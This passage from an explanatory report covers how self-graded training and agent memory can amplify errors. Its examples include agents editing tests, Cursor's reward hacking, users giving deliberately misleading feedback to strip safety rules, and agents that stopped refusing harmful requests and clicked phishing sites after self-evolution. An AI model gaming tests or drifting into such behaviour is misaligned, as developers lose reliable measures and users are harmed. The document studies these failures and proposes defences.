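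Standard evaluations can also miss a habit that nobody thought to measure. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and similar creatures to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and needed a separate instruction to suppress those words.

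OpenAI found the cause by comparing responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward favoured those with them in 76.2% of the datasets. This is a practical version of comparing m₁ with m₀, and a developer can do it before training. For the billing agent, the developer would collect several attempts at each task and check whether those with edited tests earn higher rewards. The release gate would then run the original tests from a copy that the agent can't change, and count how often the agent edits tests without being asked. Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks with tests as the reward, so even tests that the agent doesn't edit need an independent check.

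### Users who steer the model on purpose

Users may also give misleading feedback deliberately, to get the model to drop a safety rule, favour a product or repeat a false claim. Liu and colleagues had already found users praising models for complying with improper requests. Meta's heart-based reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so Meta kept the hostile examples and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

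Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method of self-distillation from user replies "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". The hindsight teacher treats a message as guidance whether it comes from a frustrated customer or from someone trying to change the model. The method adapted quickly in the personalisation test, which is useful when a person changes their mind but may also make a model easy to steer in a harmful direction.

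One group can dominate the evidence on a narrow topic even when the log has many other users. Suppose a log contains a million sessions, but only 200 concern a particular accounting rule, and one group wrote 150 of those. That group supplied 75% of the evidence about the rule with only 0.015% of the sessions. Limiting each account's influence would help if the developer applied the limit within each topic as well as across the whole log, but a coordinated group could still spread its feedback over many accounts.

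Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest, but don't test, adding principles to the hindsight teacher's prompt so that it interprets feedback in light of what the model should and shouldn't do. These principles might lead the teacher to ignore a request to break a safety rule, but a false statement about a company's invoices wouldn't conflict with any general principle. Training a separate model for each user would keep one person's feedback out of everyone else's model. But if several people rely on the same billing system, an agent trained on false feedback from one of them can still send the wrong invoices to all their customers.

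## How small errors grow over repeated rounds

One round of training on a wrong verdict usually does little damage. But the changed agent writes the next set of logs, and the next round learns from those. In their survey, Yang, Xerri and colleagues include this reuse in their definition of self-improvement, where each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". They are describing progress, but the loop can amplify mistakes in the same way.

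### A calculation over several rounds

Suppose an agent attempts a set of tasks, a grader accepts some of the attempts, and training makes the agent reproduce exactly the accepted mixture. (This is a deliberately simple calculation with invented rates, not a result from a published study.) Let p be the agent's success rate, t the share of right work that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong work that it accepts. The accepted attempts then contain right and wrong work in the ratio t × p to f × (1 − p), so

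new odds of success = (t / f) × old odds of success

The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a 40% success rate means odds of 2 to 3.

The grader from the earlier examples accepts 90% of right work and 30% of wrong work, so the odds of success triple each round. The success rate rises from 40% to 67% and then to 86%, even though a third of the first round's training examples are failures. Random grading errors slow the agent's improvement but don't reverse it. Even a grader that reversed 45% of its verdicts at random would multiply the odds by about 1.2 (0.55/0.45) each round. Success falls only where the grader accepts wrong work more often than right work (f > t).

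A blind spot is a kind of task where errors grow each round because the grader accepts wrong work more often than right work. Suppose the grader applies the mistaken rule that every fourth year is a leap year. If it accepts 60% of the wrong date functions, many of which make the same mistake, and only 30% of the right ones, the odds of success halve each round.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
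|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, real success | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| Blind spot, real success | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Blind spot, success according to the grader | 48% | 53% | 56% |
| All tasks, real success, if a fifth are in the blind spot | 40% | 58% | 71% |

In the blind spot, the grader's scores rise steadily because the agent produces more of the work that the grader rates highly. A developer who measured real success across all tasks would also see improvement at first. After more rounds, the success rate would level off near 80%, with the agent getting nearly every ordinary task right and nearly every date task wrong. From that overall rate alone, the developer might wrongly conclude that the agent had reached the limit of its ability.

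When GPT-5.2 graded the file-based tasks described earlier, the measured f exceeded t. At those rates, an agent that started at 40% would fall to about 23% after ten rounds. The rates are averages, so the grader may have been much worse on some kinds of task and better on others.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge without a reference answer can evaluate answers only as well as it can solve the problems itself, and that this limit explains where graders fail better than general bias does. Some work is easier to check than to do, but developers still have reason to look for blind spots in the tasks that the model most often gets wrong.

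### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the grader's error rates stay constant. But if the same model acts and grades, training also changes the grader. Even with a fixed grader, a better agent's failures may be harder to detect, as Li found with code patches. If the grader accepted 30% of wrong work on ordinary tasks in the first round, 50% in the second and 70% in the third, success would reach 82% after the third round instead of 95%.

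It also assumes unlimited attempts. Once success in the blind spot has dropped to 14%, only about 4% of attempts are both correct and accepted. With 20 attempts, there is a 42% chance that the training data contains no correct date function. An agent that imitated such data exactly would never write one again, and a better grader in the next round couldn't help, because it would have no correct attempts to accept.

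Real training is less exact than the calculation, which can help or hurt. An agent that learns to check its assumptions on ordinary tasks might also do so on date tasks. Wilson and colleagues saw something like this when some wrong majority answers became right during training. But a bad habit can also spread from date tasks to ordinary ones. The agent also receives new requests over time, whereas the calculation repeats the same ones.

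### Errors that persist in the weights

Yuan, Pang and colleagues ran an influential early test of repeated self-grading in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a small set of human examples. The model wrote several answers to each new prompt, scored them out of five, and then trained on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The improved model repeated the process. Over three versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on general instructions rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%, and its judgements agreed more closely with people's.

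This was good evidence that a model could improve in both roles for a few rounds. However, the answers more than doubled in length, and another language model judged the comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect a shared preference for longer answers. The improvement was weakest in maths and logical reasoning. Two rounds of self-graded training are too few to show whether the gains would last.

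In later, longer experiments, models that trained on their own majority votes often improved for hundreds of steps and then collapsed. The calculation helps explain why the improvement came first. At first, the reward accepts right answers more often than wrong ones on enough problems for accuracy to rise. Once the model finds a stock answer that the reward always accepts, f for that answer is 1, and no attempt to solve the problem can earn a higher reward.

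#### Damage outside the graded task

An agent can also deteriorate in ways that the grader doesn't check. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such harmful changes "misevolution". It tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. All the models became less safe on the benchmarks used. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety tests every ten steps showed a gradual decline rather than a sudden failure.

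Correct grades for the code wouldn't prevent this, because they don't measure whether the model refuses a harmful request. In the same study, a computer-use agent was trained on tasks chosen in response to its recent failures. It had previously refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. After training, it carried out such instructions and clicked on phishing sites.

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that adapting to new kinds of task often damaged abilities that agents already had, whether they changed their weights, memory, skills or workflows. A month of training on logs about dates could make the billing agent worse at tax calculations, even if every grade in the logs was correct.

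### Errors that persist in a memory store

A bad record of past sessions can make an agent behave worse even when its weights are fixed. Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B that worked through software tasks for three rounds and summarised strategies from its trajectories. With those strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

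The strategies came from ordinary software work, so no attacker had to plant anything in the memory. But the comparison doesn't show which strategies caused the change. A long block of general advice about completing coding tasks might have had a similar effect. A developer could test this by replacing the stored strategies with advice of the same length from a programming manual.

In a second experiment, on shortcuts, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had scored well before but now worked against the user or the company. For example, a service agent might offer a refund nobody had requested because earlier refunds had drawn good feedback. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because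 the researchers wrote the records themselves, this experiment doesn't show how often agents build up such biased memories on their own. The researchers report similar results when agents built their memories in simulated conversations.

The odds calculation has a counterpart in memory. When an agent stores a shortcut, more of its sessions use it, and if those sessions get favourable feedback, the evidence for the shortcut grows. Zhang and colleagues designed ECOS partly because mistakes in the lessons an agent writes for itself can also return through later weight updates.

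#### Losing what the model didn't already know

Repeated rewriting can damage a memory store by losing information, even if it adds nothing false. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had a model rewrite skills, which are lessons written as reusable procedures, for 30 rounds without any feedback on whether they worked. In a check on 20 tasks with 1,800 items, the loss rate was 49.5 percentage points higher for items outside the model's prior knowledge than for items it tended to write by itself.

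The result held when the researchers repeated the judging. A second run of the same judge gave a difference of 51.4 points, and two other models gave 52.5 and 40.7. When the researchers swapped in a skill from a different task, which should have preserved none of the original items, the judges marked only 1.3% to 1.5% as kept.

For the billing agent, the unfamiliar item might be that this company uses invoice dates. General advice such as "check edge cases" would probably remain, because the model would write it anyway. Rewriting would then remove the information that made the log worth learning from. The experiment gave the model no feedback, so its results don't apply to a dreaming job that can return to the original sessions and check what is missing.

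#### When a library can't remove its bad lessons

Adding skills to a library without removing any also makes the right one harder to retrieve and causes the agent to apply skills where they don't belong, according to *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). In benchmark results the paper cites, human-written skills raised performance by 16.2 points, while model-written skills brought no gain.

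The same researchers built a system that tracks each skill's record and removes those that do badly. In *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), one model with fixed weights plays every role. It solves tasks, diagnoses failures, and writes a new skill when at least three failures share a pattern. After a skill has had at least 100 uses, the system scores it:

score = (successes − failures) / uses

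It retires the skill if the score is −0.10 or lower, which means a pass rate of 45% or less. The library holds at most 50 active skills, and retired ones stay in the records in case the developer wants them back.

On 40 difficult programming tasks kept out of training, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten of 100 rounds, while a version without skills barely changed. The system wrote about 152 skills and retired 89. This is strong evidence that a memory store can keep improving for many rounds, though here a program graded every attempt by running tests.

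The researchers also derive a limit on how far the library could lower performance below that of an agent without skills, which is 35 percentage points with their settings. In their main experiment, the agent's success rate without skills was only 25.8%, so it could not have fallen that far anyway and the limit guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that a skill's score is an unbiased measure of how much the skill improves results, but the formula above measures something else. A useful skill that raised success from 26% to 40% would score −0.20, and the system would retire it.

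This may help explain why stricter rules did so badly. When the system retired skills at a score of zero after only 20 uses, the gain disappeared and performance fell by 1.9 points. The paper reasonably attributes this to unlucky results in small samples, but the rule would also discard any skill that succeeded half the time or less, however much it helped.

#### The error rate that more data cannot fix

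The guarantee in *Ratchet* also requires unbiased grades. *The Blind Curator* (2026), by the same team, examines what happens when a model replaces the tests. The team added errors to correct grades to isolate their effect. Bad skills were still retired when the errors went in both directions. Above a sharp threshold, however, errors that turned failures into passes stopped retirement, and no amount of extra data could restore it.

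The scoring rule explains why such a threshold exists. Suppose the harmful lesson about updating date tests never produces a working function.

| Grader | Share of uses marked as passes | Score | Retired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0% | −1.00 | Yes |
| Reverses 20% of verdicts at random | 20% | −0.60 | Yes |
| Accepts 30% of failures | 30% | −0.40 | Yes |
| Accepts 60% of failures | 60% | +0.20 | No |

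This lesson never works, but the system would keep it if the grader accepted more than 45% of failures. Above that threshold, running the lesson 10,000 times instead of 100 would only make the wrong score more precise. If a lesson succeeded in 20% of uses and the grader accepted 90% of successes, the threshold would fall to about 34%.

These thresholds come from simple arithmetic on one retirement rule, so they aren't universal. But two of the graders Li tested on code patches were well above 45%, lenient enough for the rule to keep even a lesson that failed every time.

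A developer may not notice that the system has stopped retiring bad skills. *The Blind Curator* found that overall quality fell only when the grading errors also prevented the system from writing new skills. A lenient grader can cause this by hiding the failures that the system learns from. Otherwise, quality held steady even though the system could no longer reject bad skills. The limit on library size still pushed some skills out, which could look like healthy maintenance.

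Comparing attempts with and without a skill avoids the problem in the scoring formula, but it shows zero benefit both when the agent has outgrown the skill and when the agent can't do the task even with it. *Beyond Gain* (2026) ran 83 tasks with and without automatically retrieved skills, under two models and two agent setups. The agent failed both times in 77% of the comparisons and succeeded both times in 6%. The paper therefore recommends retiring a skill only when the agent succeeds without it. That rule removed 18 skills with no detectable loss, whereas deleting all the skills caused a 19.1-point loss.

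#### Evidence that self-grading can be good enough

Some memory systems perform nearly as well with their own grades as with correct ones. *HyperSkill* (2026), which stores skills in a network that records which ones occur together, tested both kinds of grading with GPT-4o. The table gives the success rates.

| Benchmark | Graded with the right answer | Self-graded |
|---|---|---|
| xBench | 62.0% | 60.0% |
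| WebWalkerQA | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| GAIA | 44.2% | 38.9% |

The paper attributes this to retrieving several entries at once, which dilutes the effect of an occasional wrong label. This should work well against scattered mistakes but less well against systematic ones, which many of the retrieved entries could share. The paper reports only overall success rates, which could hide a small group of tasks that got steadily worse.

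### Traits that a filter cannot see

A developer who reads the training examples and removes anything suspicious may still fail to stop bad habits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on only those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and over 60% of the time after it.

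The effect also occurred with a teacher that had learned harmful behaviour. The researchers removed numbers with obvious negative associations, but some of the student's later answers were still harmful. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, or from closely related ones, and generally did not appear otherwise. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights, a small training step towards any of the teacher's outputs also makes the student more like the teacher in general. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, did not pass on the trait.

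Self-distillation nearly always meets this condition, because teacher and student start from the same model. If one version of the billing agent has become willing to edit tests, a developer could remove every session with an edited test and train the original model on the rest, and some of that willingness might still carry over. Nobody has shown this with ordinary session logs. The experiments used large amounts of output from teachers that were deliberately given strong traits. A written lesson should be much safer in this respect, because people can read it and the traits did not transfer through text in the prompt.

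### Model collapse and the value of old data

Even without a grader, repeated training on a model's own output can make its behaviour narrower. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Each version of a model produces a finite sample, which may include few or no rare cases. The next version trains on that sample, so it produces those cases even less often. If 1% of billing requests involve a leap year, a sample of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of including none.

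The best-known reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), points out that developers can keep their old data. It compares replacing the training set each round with adding new model output to all the earlier data, including the original human data. Models got steadily worse when the data was replaced but did not collapse when it accumulated.

In a simplified statistical model, the error caused by random noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each new dataset replaces the last. If the data accumulate, the error grows as

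1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times its first value with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation. When data accumulates, the noise from each new round matters less because that round's data joins a larger collection.

Keeping old data protects against lost variety, but only partly against a biased grader. Suppose half the training examples in each round of the earlier calculation came from the agent's original, unfiltered attempts. Success in the blind spot would level off at about 28% instead of approaching zero. But success on ordinary tasks would level off at about 61%, because the original failures would stay in the data. If the developer has examples that have been checked and are correct, keeping those would be better than keeping everything.

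### Checks that break the loop

#### Fixed outside tests for each kind of task

The original date tests would expose the blind spot because their results don't depend on the grader's judgments. The tests have to stay the same from round to round and be kept out of the training data, and the developer has to look at date tasks separately. Every version would pass a release check based only on overall success, which rose from 40% to 58% to 71%.

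Each category also needs enough tests. If a set of 100 tasks includes 20 about dates, the drop from 40% to 25% in the first round is about as large as the sampling error. With about 75 date tasks, the same drop would be twice the sampling error.

If the developer doesn't know which categories to separate, comparing the grader's verdicts with real outcomes can help find them. *Skill-V* (2026) does this for individual skills. Each skill comes with criteria for judging whether the agent applied it properly, and the system compares those judgements with what happened in the environment. When the two disagree, it revises the skill's instructions, its conditions for use, or its criteria. Disagreements that cluster around date functions would point to a weakness in the grader that nobody had thought to test.

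If no automatic test exists, the developer can again estimate the grader's error rates from a small sample that people have checked. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such estimates when testing whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. To find blind spots, the developer would need separate estimates for each kind of task.

*The Blind Curator* proposes an audit before deployment that takes less work: the developer plants known defects and counts how many the grader passes. For the billing agent, the developer could take working date functions, remove the leap-year exception for years such as 2100, and give the grader both versions. This estimates t and f directly, since the developer knows which functions are broken. Planted defects may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, though, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

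#### A grader outside the training loop

If the grader changes each round, a rising score may mean better work or a more lenient grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) makes the general point that replacing the judge in evaluations can change the scores of identical responses. A grader with fixed weights keeps the scores comparable. If the developer has to replace it, both graders should score the same old sessions, so that any difference in scores comes from the graders, not the agent.

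Even if the grader stays the same every round, it must also have information or abilities that the agent lacks, such as access to the original test or a calendar. Without that advantage, an unchanging grader gives the agent more time to learn the grader's weaknesses. The grader in the calculation never changed, and the agent still got worse in the blind spot.

#### Returning to an earlier version

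Restoring an earlier version undoes several bad rounds at once. *Ratchet* saves its best library and restores it if performance on separate test tasks stays more than 10 points below the best result for five rounds in a row. Waiting five rounds prevents a single unlucky round from triggering a rollback.

A return works only if the measurement that triggers it can detect the damage. In the blind-spot case, the grader's figures rise from 48% to 56%, so they would never trigger a return, and neither would overall success. The rule would need to track success on date tasks separately, using the original tests.

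The developer can also reject a bad change before it enters the store. *GRASP* (2026) validates each proposed addition, revision or removal of a skill. To discourage changes that would break unrelated tasks, it also shows the model proposing them some successful sessions and a list of other known problems. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that accepting a skill because the whole library improved can hide large differences between skills. A skill's value can depend on which others are present, and one that helps in one field can do harm in another. The paper measures each skill's effect by removing it from the library, and repeats the test with different libraries and in different fields. A test of the whole library might not reveal the harmful lesson about date tests, but the developer could detect it if removing it raised success on date tasks.

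After restoring an earlier version, the developer also has to decide what to do with the faulty versions' logs. Training on those sessions again with the same grades will start to reproduce the fault. The user requests in them are still useful, so the restored agent can attempt them again, and the developer can use the original tests to choose which attempts to keep.
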